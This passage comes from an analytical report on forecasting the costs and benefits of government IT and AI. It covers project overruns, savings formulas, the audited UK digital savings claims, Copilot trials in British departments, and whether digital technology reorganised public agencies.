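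| Danish, above 200 million kroner, under the model | 6 | 80% | 26% | 16% | 31 months |
| Danish, below 200 million kroner | 62 | 12% | 2% | 9% | 4 months |
| Norwegian, above about 200 million Danish kroner | 13 | 2% | −3% | −5% | 29 months |

One project out of six accounts for nearly all of the 80% average in the second row, which illustrates the fat tail on a small scale. The Danish success was also mostly with smaller projects, which cost about €5 million on average. This seems to conflict with the 2022 study, where size made no difference to the tail, but samples of six and eight are too small to settle the disagreement.

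Norway's projects were as large and as late as Denmark's large ones, but they hardly overran their budgets. Since 2000 Norway has required estimates to give a range of probable costs, and outside experts must check them before parliament commits the money. Part of the low overrun may therefore come from more generous budgets. That would still be an improvement in forecasting, even if Norway paid just as much for its systems.

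In both countries, projects took longer than planned on average. The finished projects in the Danish ministry's review were meant to take an average of 19 months but took 25, an overrun of 32%, compared with Budzier and Flyvbjerg's 24%. The ministry suggests this is because Danish projects usually carry a reserve of 10–15% of their cost for unexpected trouble but are not required to reserve extra time. Of the 62 projects running late, 19 had stayed within budget or were still expected to.

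It is less clear what the successful teams did right. Alami and colleagues interviewed staff from 12 of the projects that finished under budget, who credited close collaboration with suppliers, tight budget control and knowledge from earlier work. But these interviews covered only successful projects, and managers of failing projects might have described their collaboration the same way. Three of the 12 projects had also reduced their planned scope. *Government IT Projects* (2022), a later chapter on the 54 projects, accepts that such cuts may help projects finish on budget, as with the National Programme's larger "underrun".

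### The Standish figures

For years the most quoted numbers on this subject came from the Standish Group, an American research firm whose first Chaos Report appeared in 1994. That report classed about 16% of software projects as successful and about 31% as cancelled. Many business cases and consultants' presentations have repeated some version of these figures, often as proof that IT projects nearly always fail.

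Researchers no longer trust the Standish Group's figures on IT project failure. Budzier and Flyvbjerg, who have no interest in making IT look safe, say that other surveys found no sign of the crisis Standish reported and that colleagues had criticised its opaque data collection. Standish's definition of success is also a problem, because it required a project to finish on time and on budget with all the planned features. If an agency's estimates are honest, so that half its projects cost slightly more than expected and half slightly less, it can never score above 50%. An agency that doubles every estimate will score close to 100%, although its forecasts are far worse.

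The same objection applies to some newer figures. McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects* reports that most projects stay within budget, but only one in 14 is both on budget and on time, and only one in 200 also delivers its promised benefits. These numbers resemble Standish's because both measures count a project that is a week late as a failure, alongside one that never worked. The size of the misses is more useful to a forecaster. In McKinsey's figures, projects that missed their targets overran by an average of 75% on cost and 46% on time.

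Discrediting Standish does not show that cancellation is rare, because the 2022 study excluded cancelled projects and the Danish research covered finished ones. These studies are good evidence of how far completed projects overrun, but they provide almost no evidence of how often governments cancel projects.

### A chatbot licence and a benefit system

Few of these projects resemble an agency giving its staff a chatbot. The supplier has already built the chatbot, and the agency pays a known fee that it can stop paying at the next renewal. In the simulation, the chatbot would be one of the 148 components that no other component depends on. If staff don't find it useful, they can go back to working as before. Security approval or slow purchasing can delay it for months, but its cost is unlikely to reach three times the contract price.

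Building AI into a tax or benefit system is much closer to the projects in the record. A model that helps decide benefit claims has to read the claimant's records and apply rules that change every year. Its answer must be in a form that the payment system accepts, with reasons that a tribunal can examine on appeal. Any of these connections can fail, and an error in the records or rules can affect every later step. Buying the model ready-made probably does little to reduce the risk, which lies in the connections.

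New government IT systems often have to connect to old ones. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee reported an estimate that 28% of the British central government's systems in 2024 were "legacy", meaning outdated and hard to maintain. Of the 72 systems officials rated most risky, 21 still had no money for repairs or replacement.

This helps to explain why so many pilots never become full services. A team can test a model on a copy of last year's data, with a few volunteers checking every answer. The full service needs live data and every connection working on the same day. If, for example, it needs twelve connections and each has an independent 95% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all twelve are ready is 0.95^12, or about 54%. The pilot may have needed none of these connections, so its success is almost no evidence that they will be ready.

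When the UK's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023, 37% were using AI, usually for one or two purposes, while 70% were piloting or planning it. The Public Accounts Committee found in 2025 that there were still few examples of AI working at scale in government, and that the responsible department had no systematic way to collect lessons from the pilots. In January 2025, the Guardian reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes. One, A-cubed, was meant to help staff guide people into work, and another, Aigent, was meant to speed up disability benefit payments.

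When the department dropped the prototype, it lost only a small test, whereas the payment card's sponsors had signed a £1 billion contract before the software existed and took almost three years to stop after the first problems appeared. An agency that runs many inexpensive trials ought to abandon most of them. But the number of pilots is a very poor basis for forecasting how many services will be working a few years later, and announcements rarely make clear whether a project is a pilot or a working service.

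AI tools that write code might change what these projects cost. If programming takes 30% of the budget for replacing an old system, cutting that part by four fifths would make the project 24% cheaper. But if officials lower their estimates to match, overruns could stay just as common. The record would improve only if the tools also addressed the causes of extreme overruns, for example by tracing which parts of an undocumented system depend on which others before anyone changes them. That work is slow and tedious for people but a natural task for AI. Every project in the 2022 study ended by 2014, and nearly all the finished Danish projects were under way before such tools worked well, so none of these distributions can be used to estimate how much difference the tools will make.

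## From time saved to money saved and productivity

An agency can deliver a widely used system on time and within budget and still spend as much as before. In most business cases for e-government, the promised savings were in staff time, so the money saved depended on what staff did with the freed hours.

### The formula and its last factor

Most savings forecasts come down to one multiplication:

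*S* = *W* × *a* × *u* × *t* × *r*

Here *S* is the yearly saving, *W* is the pay bill, *a* is the share of staff who have access to the tool, *u* is the share of those staff who use it, and *t* is the share of users' working time that the tool saves. The realised share, *r*, is the part of the saved time that becomes more output, better service or lower spending.

A hypothetical agency has a pay bill of £100 million. It gives a tool to 80% of its staff, half of them use it, and users save 5% of their time (*t*). Multiplying these figures gives a forecast of 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05, or £2 million a year. If the agency gets something of value from only 30% of the saved time, the figure is £600,000. A forecaster who stops at *t* has in effect set this last factor to 1, which assumes that the agency gets value from all the saved time.

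Forecasters usually stopped there, partly for practical reasons. An agency can measure access, use and time during a pilot, but it can measure the realised share only later, from budgets and output, and only if it knew what its work cost beforehand. People seeking approval for a project also had little reason to include a factor that could only reduce the estimate.

Small time savings are particularly hard to use. If each person saves 5% of their time, it takes 20 people to free one post, and a team of six frees less than a third of one. The six might answer letters sooner, check their work more carefully or go home on time. Faster replies are a gain, but they don't lower the pay bill unless the agency cuts a post, pays less overtime or avoids hiring someone. The realised share therefore has a cash part and a service part, and a forecast of savings for a finance ministry needs to estimate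 the cash part.

### Britain's Digital Efficiency Report

GDS's *Digital Efficiency Report* (November 2012) forecast that moving central government's transactions online would save £1.7 billion to £1.8 billion a year. Departments ran more than 650 transactional services at a cost of £6 billion to £9 billion, so the forecast implied a cut of about a fifth. Around 65% of the saving would go to the government and the rest to users, through lower fees. GDS left out the cost of building the new services, which it described as "not trivial".

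GDS estimated the savings in two ways. It first took 17 services that had already moved partly online, worked out how much each had saved for every percentage point of transactions that shifted, and scaled the result up to £1.8 billion. It then took each department's spending on transactions and applied typical cost ratios between online, telephone and face-to-face service, which gave £1.7 billion. Some of those ratios came from the same 17 services, so the two estimates are not fully independent and their close match is weaker evidence that either is right.

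GDS assumed 82% digital uptake for every service with more than 10,000 transactions a year. That was the share of British adults who were online and able to use a simple digital service, so GDS assumed that everyone who could switch would. It also expected services to go from 20% to 80% online in three to five years, whereas American e-filing took 14. These assumptions were reasonable for some large services. In 2012, 77% of practical driving tests were booked online, rising to over 98% three years later, according to the Government Digital Service's *How digital and technology transformation saved £1.7bn last year* (2015).

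The share of savings actually realised is harder to find, but an annex of the 2012 report allows a rough estimate. GDS recalculated the total saving with other cost ratios. With ratios based on councils' average costs, where an online transaction costs 3% as much as a face-to-face one, the saving was £3.7 billion. With ratios based on what the case-study services had saved, it was £1.4 billion, or 38% as much. Councils and central departments do different work, so 38% is only an indication, but it suggests that services had captured well under half of the saving implied by unit costs. GDS also concluded that past projects had not necessarily realised the full benefits.

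Much of such a gap comes from using average costs to estimate savings. The agency that ran driving tests put the cost of a booking at £4.11 by telephone and £0.22 online. Suppose a call centre takes a million bookings a year at £4.11 each, and 60% of its cost is fixed, in buildings, supervisors and systems. If half the callers go online, the unit costs imply a saving of £1.9 million. But the fixed costs stay, so the centre saves only 40% of the cost of those calls. After paying for the online bookings, the agency is about £0.7 million better off, and it gets the rest only when it closes the centre.

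The driving test agency closed one of its two dedicated contact centres in 2008, and staff working on bookings fell from 400 in 2003 to 75 in 2012. That 81% fall was slightly more than the share of bookings that had moved online, so the realised share was close to 1. The online system had removed a whole task from the agency, which is much easier to turn into money than a few minutes saved from everyone's day. HMRC also cut more than 2,700 full-time posts over five years as tax returns moved online.

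GDS extrapolated these results to the rest of government. It expected 78% of the savings to come from staff costs and converted that share into "at least 40,000" posts, although its own inputs (78% of £1.8 billion, at £36,000 a post) give 39,000. It warned that staff savings "can often be difficult to realise in practice" but did not adjust the total.

### What the auditors found

In 2012 GDS forecast that the yearly saving would rise from £0.16 billion in 2012–13 to £0.60 billion in 2014–15 and £1.04 billion in 2016–17. (It labelled these figures "cumulative", but they add up to its forecast for the whole period only if each covers a single year.) In October 2015 GDS announced that digital and technology transformation had saved £1.7 billion in 2014–15. This was more than the forecast for 2016–17, so it could have looked as if the forecast had come true early.

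The two figures measured different things. The 2012 forecast covered transactions moving online, while the 2015 claim covered every kind of saving on technology. GDS credited just over £600 million of it to its own work:

| Source of the saving, 2014–15 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Controls on departments' technology spending | 391.0 |
| A shared network for public bodies | 103.8 |
| Moving departments' websites to GOV.UK | 61.5 |
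| The Verify identity service | 36.5 |
| Redesigned services, where not counted elsewhere | 7.3 |

By coincidence, the total matches the £0.60 billion that GDS had forecast for that year from online transactions, but redesigned services account for about 1% of the total. That 1% excludes departments' own savings from online services, which would fall within the other £1.1 billion that GDS did not break down.

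The largest item, spending controls, consists of savings against planned spending. If a department asks for £50 million for a new system and GDS persuades it to manage with £30 million, GDS can record a £20 million saving. But the department may have asked for too much, or it may spend the £20 million on something else. The National Audit Office's *The 2012-13 savings reported by the Efficiency and Reform Group* (2013) separated cuts in cash spending from changes in planned spending, put GDS's claims in the second group, and warned that those savings were less certain. A year later the auditors found GDS's method inconsistent, according to Computer Weekly's *NAO criticises GDS IT savings method*, and GDS changed its figures. The auditors' figure for 2013–14 was £91 million, less than the government had first claimed (The Register's *NAO slaps down Cabinet Office gov-IT savings claims AGAIN*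 (2014)).

Verify's £36.5 million was also an avoided cost. When a reader of the 2015 announcement asked whose budget had fallen, a reply explained that the Department for Work and Pensions had used Verify instead of building its own identity system. National Technology News' *NAO delivers damning report on Gov.Verify* reports that GDS later cut its forecast of Verify's benefits for the four years to 2019–20 from £873 million to £217 million. The new forecast was 25% of the old one, and auditors expected Verify to have 22% of its forecast users by 2020, so low uptake would account for nearly all of the cut. Even then the auditors could not "replicate or validate" the claimed savings, according to Computer Weekly's *GDS cut expected benefits of troubled Gov.uk Verify system by 75%*.

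The best test of the 2012 forecast was the 25 busy services that GDS and departments chose to redesign from end to end. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) reports GDS's own comparison of their costs with ten years of expected benefits. The expected benefits exceeded the costs for 12 services and fell short for 10, and departments supplied no data for the other three. In nearly two thirds of the 25, the new online service had not made the older systems behind it any more efficient.

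Nobody can calculate the size of the error in the £1.7 billion forecast, because too few services recorded their costs. GDS published performance data on 802 services, but only 118 of them, or 15%, gave a cost per transaction. In 2002, according to the National Audit Office, 14 of 20 departments had already named the lack of baseline data as a problem in their own e-government strategies. In September 2025 the auditors found that some departments still did not know what individual services cost. PublicTechnology's *Great services drive had limited progress, NAO report finds* (2025) reports that a programme to establish the costs of the 75 most important services and bring most of them up to a "great" standard closed with 29 at that standard.

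Staff numbers are a cruder check. In 2012 the government planned to shrink the civil service by about 23%, to 380,000 by 2015, and GDS expected online services to contribute. By 2023 the civil service again employed over half a million people, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023), roughly as many as in 2010. Brexit and the pandemic had created a great deal of new work, so online services may well have saved posts that were then needed for other work. The auditors concluded that a decade of attempts at digital transformation had had "little lasting success". They blamed the habit of building new online forms on top of old systems, which left staff to make up for missing functions by hand.

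### American health records

In the best-known American forecast of this kind, Richard Hillestad and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, estimated in 2005 that electronic health records could save the United States more than $81 billion a year once about 90% of hospitals and doctors used them. Most of the savings would come from efficiency, such as shorter hospital stays and less time on paperwork, and a smaller part from fewer harmful drug errors. Companies that sold health technology, including Cerner and General Electric, helped pay for the work.

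Hillestad's team described the figure as potential savings and openly assumed that hospitals and doctors would connect their systems and change how they worked, which set the realised share near its maximum. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, objected that potential savings were different from the likely effect. It also noted that RAND had drawn on studies that found benefits and left out those that did not. Like interviewing only early starters, this selection bias raises the estimate of *t* even before *r* is applied. Congress nonetheless put tens of billions of dollars into incentives for electronic records in 2009.

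Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones, also at RAND, reassessed the forecast in 2013. They found mixed evidence on efficiency and safety, and noted that annual health spending had grown by about $800 billion since the forecast. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and providers who had not reorganised care around the new records. They still thought the savings were achievable.

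The $800 billion increase in spending is weak evidence about the effect of electronic records, since an ageing population and rising prices would have pushed spending up anyway. Uptake is a better guide to which factor failed. The share of hospitals with at least a basic electronic record rose from about 9% in 2008 to 44% in 2012 and 84% in 2015, so slow adoption was a reasonable explanation in 2013 but a much weaker one a few years later. By then there was also evidence that the records could take more of some staff's time than they saved. In a 2016 study, Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 American doctors, who spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients.

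### What researchers measured

Other researchers looked for the effect of computers in output figures instead of business cases. William Lehr and Frank Lichtenberg matched official figures on output per employee in 44 US federal agencies with a market research firm's data on the agencies' computers, for 1987 to 1992. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.06, so an agency with 10% more computer capital produced about 0.6% more output. That was more than computers' share of costs would suggest, so the computers seem to have paid for themselves. The sample leaned towards agencies with countable output, such as claims processed. Better-run agencies may also have bought more computers, in which case good management explains part of the effect.

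Luis Garicano and Paul Heaton found less encouraging results in American police departments from 1987 to 2003. Adopting more information technology did not by itself reduce crime or raise the share of crimes solved. Departments improved when they combined the technology with particular management practices. Police work is also harder to measure than claims processing. Computers may lead officers to record more offences, which makes a department look worse in the statistics even if it has improved.

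In 2002 James Danziger and Kim Viborg Andersen reviewed 49 empirical studies, published between 1987 and 2000, with 230 findings on the effects of information technology on public administration. The findings were most often positive on efficiency and productivity, and more often negative on matters such as privacy and employees' job satisfaction. Counting findings is a weak method because a small gain in one office counts as much as a large loss in a ministry, and because journals may prefer to publish studies of projects that had an effect.

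The three pieces of work are compatible. Computers raised output in agencies that processed large numbers of similar cases, but did much less by themselves where the work depended on judgement or nobody could count the result. The Land Registry, which records property ownership in England and Wales, belongs to the first group because it does one kind of work in large volumes and knew what each unit cost. It cut its cost per unit of work from £27 to £22 in real terms, a fall of 19%, and the auditors credited information technology. Part of the fall could also reflect a busier property market, which spreads fixed costs over more transactions.

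The gains look much smaller in national statistics. Esnaashari and colleagues cite official figures in which the productivity of British public services grew by 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, or about 4.5% over the 22 years. In 2002 the National Audit Office suggested, based on private-sector experience, that an organisation could realistically save up to 10% of its running costs.

The figure does not show that two decades of e-government achieved almost nothing. Productivity is output divided by inputs, and inputs rose quickly in the early 2000s, when the government hired many more teachers and nurses for reasons unrelated to computers. For defence and some other services, statisticians have assumed that output grows exactly as fast as inputs, so measured productivity there could not change, whatever effect the technology had.

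Transactions are also too small a part of public spending for savings on them to show up in the national figure. Central government spent about £456 billion on day-to-day running costs and grants in 2020–21. GDS put the cost of transactions at £6 billion to £9 billion, which is 2% of that at most. The years and price levels differ, but the full £1.8 billion of savings forecast in 2012, if achieved on schedule, would have been about 0.4% of the total. The national figure would therefore look nearly the same whether or not the forecast was right.

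### Three evaluations of one AI assistant

British departments have tested generative AI mostly through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Microsoft office programs. The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran the largest trial, with 20,000 staff, from 30 September to 31 December 2024 (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*). Staff reported saving 26 minutes a day on average (Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*). In a working day of 7 hours 24 minutes, that makes *t* about 5.9%.

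GDS got the 26-minute figure by asking users, without a comparison group. People find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken another way. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them down by 19%. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, but the experiment shows that users can be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

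The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested the same product for longer, from October 2024 to March 2025, with 3,549 staff. All of them worked in central office roles, so the trial left out people in jobcentres (Markson 2026, *Copilot trial*). The evaluators surveyed both users and colleagues without a licence, which helps to separate the tool's effect from other influences. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* gives an average saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, or 4.3% of the working day. The answers were still people's own estimates, and staff who wanted a licence may have differed from those who did without.

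The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences for three months as part of the cross-government trial (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). Most went to volunteers and about 30% to staff chosen at random. The evaluators looked at individual tasks and at what happened to the time saved. Users saved some time on most tasks, and the most on writing, but the evaluators "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity" (Civil Service World, 2025, *Copilot*). According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, users reported that scheduling took about 35 minutes longer with Copilot and generating images about 30 minutes longer, and colleagues outside the pilot noticed no change in output.

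| | Cross-government | Work and Pensions | Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20,000 | 3,549, central office only | 1,000 |
| Length | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Comparison | None | Staff without licences | Interviews with colleagues outside the pilot |
| Time saved per day | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | No single figure; gains on writing, losses on some tasks |
| Evidence on *r* | None | Users' ratings of quality | No evidence of higher productivity |
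| Source | Government Digital Service | Department for Work and Pensions | Civil Service World |

The estimate was smaller where the evaluators had a comparison group, as one would expect if users overstate their savings, but the two groups of staff also did different jobs. The business department's result doesn't prove that Copilot does nothing. Productivity was not a main aim of that evaluation, so the evaluators collected little data on it, and a thousand people saving a few minutes each would hardly change a ministry's visible output in three months. The realised share may have been low, or it may not have been measured properly. In the ten-country survey, 79% of users thought AI had made them more productive, but that doesn't settle the matter either.

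A cheap tool can be worth buying even if only a small share of the time it saves is put to good use. If an official costs £45,000 a year, saving 19 minutes a day is worth about £1,900 a year. A Copilot licence costs roughly £300 a year at list price, so it pays for itself if 16% of the saved time is put to good use. Buying the licences could therefore be reasonable even when cutting the department's budget by £1,900 per official would not be.

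A few offices have measured processing times rather than relying only on users' opinions. In *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Gomes (2026) reports on two internal control units of the Federal District government in Brazil, where staff took a 20-hour course and then used free versions of commercial chatbots. The government's case-management system recorded the processing times. At the health department's unit, the average time per case fell by 18% in 2024, from almost 18 days in 2023. At the economic development department's unit, it fell by 50% in 2025, and staff produced 85% more technical reports.

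These figures are closer to *r* than anything in the Copilot trials because they count finished work, but the design is weak. Gomes had no comparison offices, and he devised the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the official report on the first unit. The 2023 baseline included a batch of cases that reached the first unit just before their legal deadlines and took an emergency task force to clear. A calmer year might have shown an improvement over that baseline without any AI. Shorter processing times also come partly from shorter queues, so halving the time does not mean halving the staff effort.

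### How the £45 billion was built

The British government hopes for much larger gains from digital technology and AI. It wants £45 billion a year in productivity savings across the public sector, with AI tools central to the plan, according to *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Horton, 2025). The figure comes from the government's *State of digital government review* (2025), which made a top-down estimate of the savings and productivity benefits of fully digitising public services. The largest part came from simplifying and automating public employees' work, and smaller parts came from moving contacts to cheaper digital channels and reducing fraud and error.

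It is therefore an estimate of potential, like RAND's. It assumes complete digitisation, gives no date for reaching it, and adds cash savings to gains in output that would never reach the Treasury. Ministers then used it as a target. The estimate also doesn't subtract the spending needed to achieve those benefits. The same review put the public sector's technology spending at around £26 billion in 2023, about 30% below comparable organisations. Closing that gap would take roughly £11 billion a year, a quarter of the promised benefit.

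About six million people work in the British public sector, and if they cost an average of £45,000 each a year, the pay bill is £270 billion. Suppose all of them, including nurses, teachers and police officers, had an assistant, used it, saved the 26 minutes a day that civil servants reported, and put every minute to good use. The formula would then give 270 × 1 × 1 × 0.059 × 1, or about £16 billion. To reach £45 billion from staff time alone, each of them would have to save a sixth of the working day, about 74 minutes.

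AI may well save that much in some jobs. The Copilot trials used models from late 2024, and current systems can complete whole tasks that those models could only help with, so a forecaster should expect *t* to rise, perhaps by a lot. Better models do not automatically raise *r*, unless they take over entire tasks and so give a manager a post or a contract to cut, as the online booking system did for driving tests.

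### Probation officers' notes

The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, a case study published in October 2026, covers Justice Transcribe, an AI tool that seems better placed than most to produce a high realised share. The tool records meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise, and writes a summary for the case file. The Ministry of Justice piloted it in 2025 and gave it to all probation officers in February and March 2026. It could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

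Hours saved are a forecast of *t*. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) multiplies the 1.2 million meetings summarised from October 2025 to late July 2026 by an assumed 10 minutes saved per meeting, which gives 200,000 hours. It calls this "an illustrative estimate only" because the calculation ignores differences in meeting length and summary quality. The software counted the meetings, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the 10 minutes.

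By 14 September 2026 the count had passed 1.5 million meetings, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. It had grown by about 300,000 in 47 days, a rate of 2.3 million a year. At 10 minutes each, that many meetings would save about 390,000 hours a year. The higher estimate of 450,000 hours would require either 16% more meetings or nearly 12 minutes saved on each. It is optimistic, but not by much if 10 minutes per meeting is right.

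The 450,000 hours saved each year amount to about one working week for each of the 12,000 or more staff who have the tool, or the work of roughly 275 full-time employees. In March 2025 the Probation Service was 1,479 probation officers short of its target, according to the National Audit Office's *Government must actively manage plan to boost weak Probation Service performance*, so the saved time would cover a little under a fifth of the gap. Managers can therefore benefit without cutting posts, and staff already report better records and fuller conversations with the people they supervise. The cash part of the realised share is probably close to zero, but the service part could be large.

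The service could judge the size of the benefit from measures such as overdue reviews, missed appointments and inspection results. But the ministry completed the national rollout within two months, so almost no officers without the tool are left for comparison. The auditors list realising the benefits as a separate step after putting the tool into use at scale. If regions had started a few months apart in random order, the ministry could have measured those benefits at little extra cost. It could still stagger the rollout this way in prisons, courts and the police, where it is considering using the tool.

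## Whether agencies were reorganised

Justice Transcribe changes how probation officers write up their meetings, but the Probation Service keeps the same offices and legal duties. Many forecasters expected the internet to go further and change which agencies existed, who ran them and what the law required them to do.

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler made a version of this forecast in 1958, predicting in the *Harvard Business Review* that computers would remove most middle managers by the 1980s and turn the organisational pyramid into something closer to an hourglass. Kraemer and King (2003) checked the prediction in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* and found that firms had become leaner and more productive but had not taken the hourglass shape.

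### The case for a transformed state

Stage models put transformation last and gave little reason to expect it. Patrick Dunleavy, Helen Margetts and colleagues offered a fuller argument in 2006. From the 1980s a reform movement called New Public Management had split ministries into smaller agencies, hired contractors and set managers targets copied from business. Dunleavy and Margetts thought that movement was fading and that digital technology would help governments put the pieces back together. They called the result "digital era governance". Tassabehj, Hackney and Popovic, in *Emergent Digital Era Governance*, summarise its three parts:

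- *Reintegration*: governments bring back together the functions that earlier reforms had scattered.
- *Holism*: agencies simplify their dealings with the public and organise themselves around what people need.
- *Digitalisation*: electronic delivery becomes the agency's main way of working instead of an addition to paper.

A government could achieve digitalisation with its departments exactly as they were, but the other two parts require a reorganisation.

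Others put dates on the change. William Eggers, Deloitte's director for public sector research, predicted in his 2005 book *Government 2.0* that digital government would be a reality well before 2016. A writer for the consultancy Cutter Consortium expected a "radically transformative" form of government between 2010 and 2020. Deloitte listed 194 trends that it considered likely, or at least possible, by 2020, but the list is no use as a forecast because a prediction that something is possible cannot turn out to be wrong.

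In *Why Didn't E-Gov Live Up to Its Promise?*, Eggers (2016) admitted that his own forecast had failed and that governments had become "wired—but not transformed". He blamed immature technology and a shortage of people who knew how to run digital services. He also said that most governments had deliberately built websites first and postponed redesigning the work behind them, and that budgets then fell. Better technology would remove the first obstacle, but governments could choose to postpone the redesign again. Eggers nonetheless concluded, in an article adapted from a new book on the subject, that conditions were finally right for transformation.

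### Kraemer and King's objection

Kenneth Kraemer and John King had studied computers in American government for decades. They thought forecasters had overlooked who decides how an agency uses its computers. The senior managers who run the departments make that decision, so a system that would abolish a department needs their support. They usually choose systems that give them better information and more control over what they already run.

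Their best evidence came from cities. Computers strengthened the manager in cities run by an appointed manager, the mayor in cities run by an elected mayor, and the individual commissioners in cities run by commissions. Research on staffing found a similar pattern. Middle managers who controlled computing tended to increase their own numbers, while top managers tended to cut middle managers, especially when money was short.

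In the 1970s the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare supported systems that would let the many agencies serving a city share information about their clients. Reformers hoped the agencies would then consolidate. The local agencies saw no benefit, and the systems disappeared along with the reform. Centralised accounting did better, even though it forced finance directors to reveal practices they had long kept to themselves. Reformers had wanted it since the early twentieth century, so the computers advanced a change that already had powerful supporters.

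Kraemer and King argued that managers understood the technology very well where their own interests were involved, contrary to the common claim that they failed to understand it. They also said that governments with more professional administrators were more likely to adopt computers.

Most of their evidence comes from the United States between the 1960s and the 1980s, and much of it from their own studies. They found very little systematic research from the 1990s onwards. Jane Fountain's work on federal agencies is a useful check because she at first expected the internet to overwhelm existing organisations, but concluded that even the most innovative uses left the underlying political relationships intact. *Transforming E-Government Knowledge through Public Management Research* points out that the argument applies only to the top of government, and that the daily work of front-line staff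 may change a great deal.

Kraemer and King were less reliable on online transactions. They introduced Forrester's forecast of online tax and fee collection with the words "hope springs eternal", yet governments probably collected the forecast amount within about two years of the forecast date. A forecaster can be right that technology will not reorganise the state and still underestimate how much government business will move online.

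### What American local governments reported

The International City/County Management Association (ICMA) sent questionnaires to the chief administrators of 7,944 American municipalities and counties in 2004, and 3,410 replied. The results in ICMA's *Electronic Government 2004* (2004) include the administrators' answers on how e-government had changed their organisations:

| Reported effect | Share of answers |
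|---|---|
| Better communication with the public | 67.8% |
| Better customer service | 55.5% |
| More demands on staff | 33.8% |
| A changed role for staff | 32.9% |
| Fewer demands on staff time | 25.6% |
| Business processes being re-engineered | 22.8% |
| Lower administrative costs | 11.0% |
| Fewer staff | 2.4% |

More administrators reported extra work for their staff than reported less. The re-engineering figure is the closest measure of reorganisation, but it covers work still under way, and an administrator could count a new permit form as re-engineering. Almost 95% of the governments with online services also kept a paper or in-person option for most of them, which means few could have closed a counter. In the ICMA (2002) survey, 1.3% had reported fewer staff. The share had nearly doubled in two years but was still tiny.

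Donald Norris and Christopher Reddick worked with ICMA on a further survey in 2011 and compared local e-government with early predictions. According to UMBC, Norris's university, they found that it mainly delivered information and services in one direction, with little interaction, and had not produced the results early writers expected. They thought this would continue for the foreseeable future.

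The two surveys are not directly comparable. ICMA's *Electronic Government 2011* covered cities of 10,000 or more people, along with counties, and had a response rate of 30%. The 2004 survey included places with as few as 2,500 people and had a response rate of 43%. Larger governments usually offer more online, and officials who are proud of their websites are probably more likely to reply. Both differences should have made 2011 look more advanced, which makes the finding of little change more convincing.

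Darrell West reached a milder conclusion in 2004 after studying American government websites, spending and public opinion. He argued that e-government had fallen short of its potential to transform services and restore trust, but could still make government more responsive. A study of websites may miss a reorganisation behind them, but the ICMA surveys asked people inside government, who rarely reported one.

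### Norris's forecast for 2020

In 2010 Norris forecast that digital government in 2020 would not differ much from the e-government of the day. Tassabehj and colleagues summarise his forecast, which has four parts:

| Expected for 2020 | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A similar range of transactions | People still mostly filed, paid, claimed and renewed, but in much larger numbers | Right about the kinds |
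| A similar degree of interactivity | Phones and online accounts made services easier to use, but most still consisted of forms | Roughly right |
| Only limited transformation | Few agencies had changed their structure because of technology | Right |
| Technology so routine that people would drop the word "electronic" | Governments mostly dropped "electronic" but replaced it with "digital" | Half right |

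These verdicts are rough because Norris gave a date but no levels, and a critic could fairly call the growth in use a significant difference. The pandemic provided evidence for both sides. Britain's Universal Credit system coped with the surge of claims in late March 2020. But in early April, the governor of New Jersey appealed publicly for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's unemployment system still depended on it.

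Norris's forecast was more accurate than others for the same date. New Zealand's government, for example, had planned to transform how people engaged with the state by 2020. Weather forecasters call a prediction that tomorrow will resemble today a persistence forecast, and they use it as the baseline that more sophisticated methods have to beat. The forecasts of transformation did not beat it. But a persistence forecast gives no warning of an abrupt change and fails completely when one comes. Its success between 2010 and 2020 is evidence that government structures changed slowly in that decade, but weaker evidence about the next one.

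### Denmark and Estonia

Some governments did reorganise. In 2012 Denmark's parliament created Udbetaling Danmark ("Payment Denmark"), a central authority that took over state pensions, housing benefit and several family benefits from the country's 98 municipalities. ATP, a large pension institution, runs it. The new authority took the work that suited computers, which was claims that staff could settle by applying fixed rules to registered data. The municipalities kept most work that needed a judgement about someone's circumstances.

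Digital records made this change much easier, because a clerk no longer had to be near the claimant or the paper file. But records alone were not enough, since other countries had similar ones and kept their local offices. The Danish parliament had to pass a law that moved the duty to pay, and the money and staff had to move with it. Denmark also had recent experience of reorganisation, having merged 271 municipalities into 98 in 2007 for reasons that had little to do with the internet.

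Estonia changed how agencies exchange information but left most of them separate. Since 2001 its X-Road system has let one public body request a record directly from another's database, so people don't have to supply the same facts twice. The law changed too, and bars agencies from setting up separate databases to collect the same data, but agencies still keep their own records. Estonia also had fewer old systems to replace than most countries, because it had regained independence only in 1991 and was rebuilding its institutions.

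Tassabehji and colleagues looked for smaller changes in eight local authorities in California and Nevada. They concluded that a chief information officer could get departments to work together by building a coalition and publicising early successes. This fits the Danish case, where people with authority pushed the change through. But the chief information officers were the study's main sources and may have overrated their own role.

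### Why offices stay open

In a hypothetical city, three departments each spend £2 million a year inspecting restaurants, one for hygiene, one for fire safety and one for alcohol licences. New software would let one inspector check all three in a single visit, saving the city £2 million.

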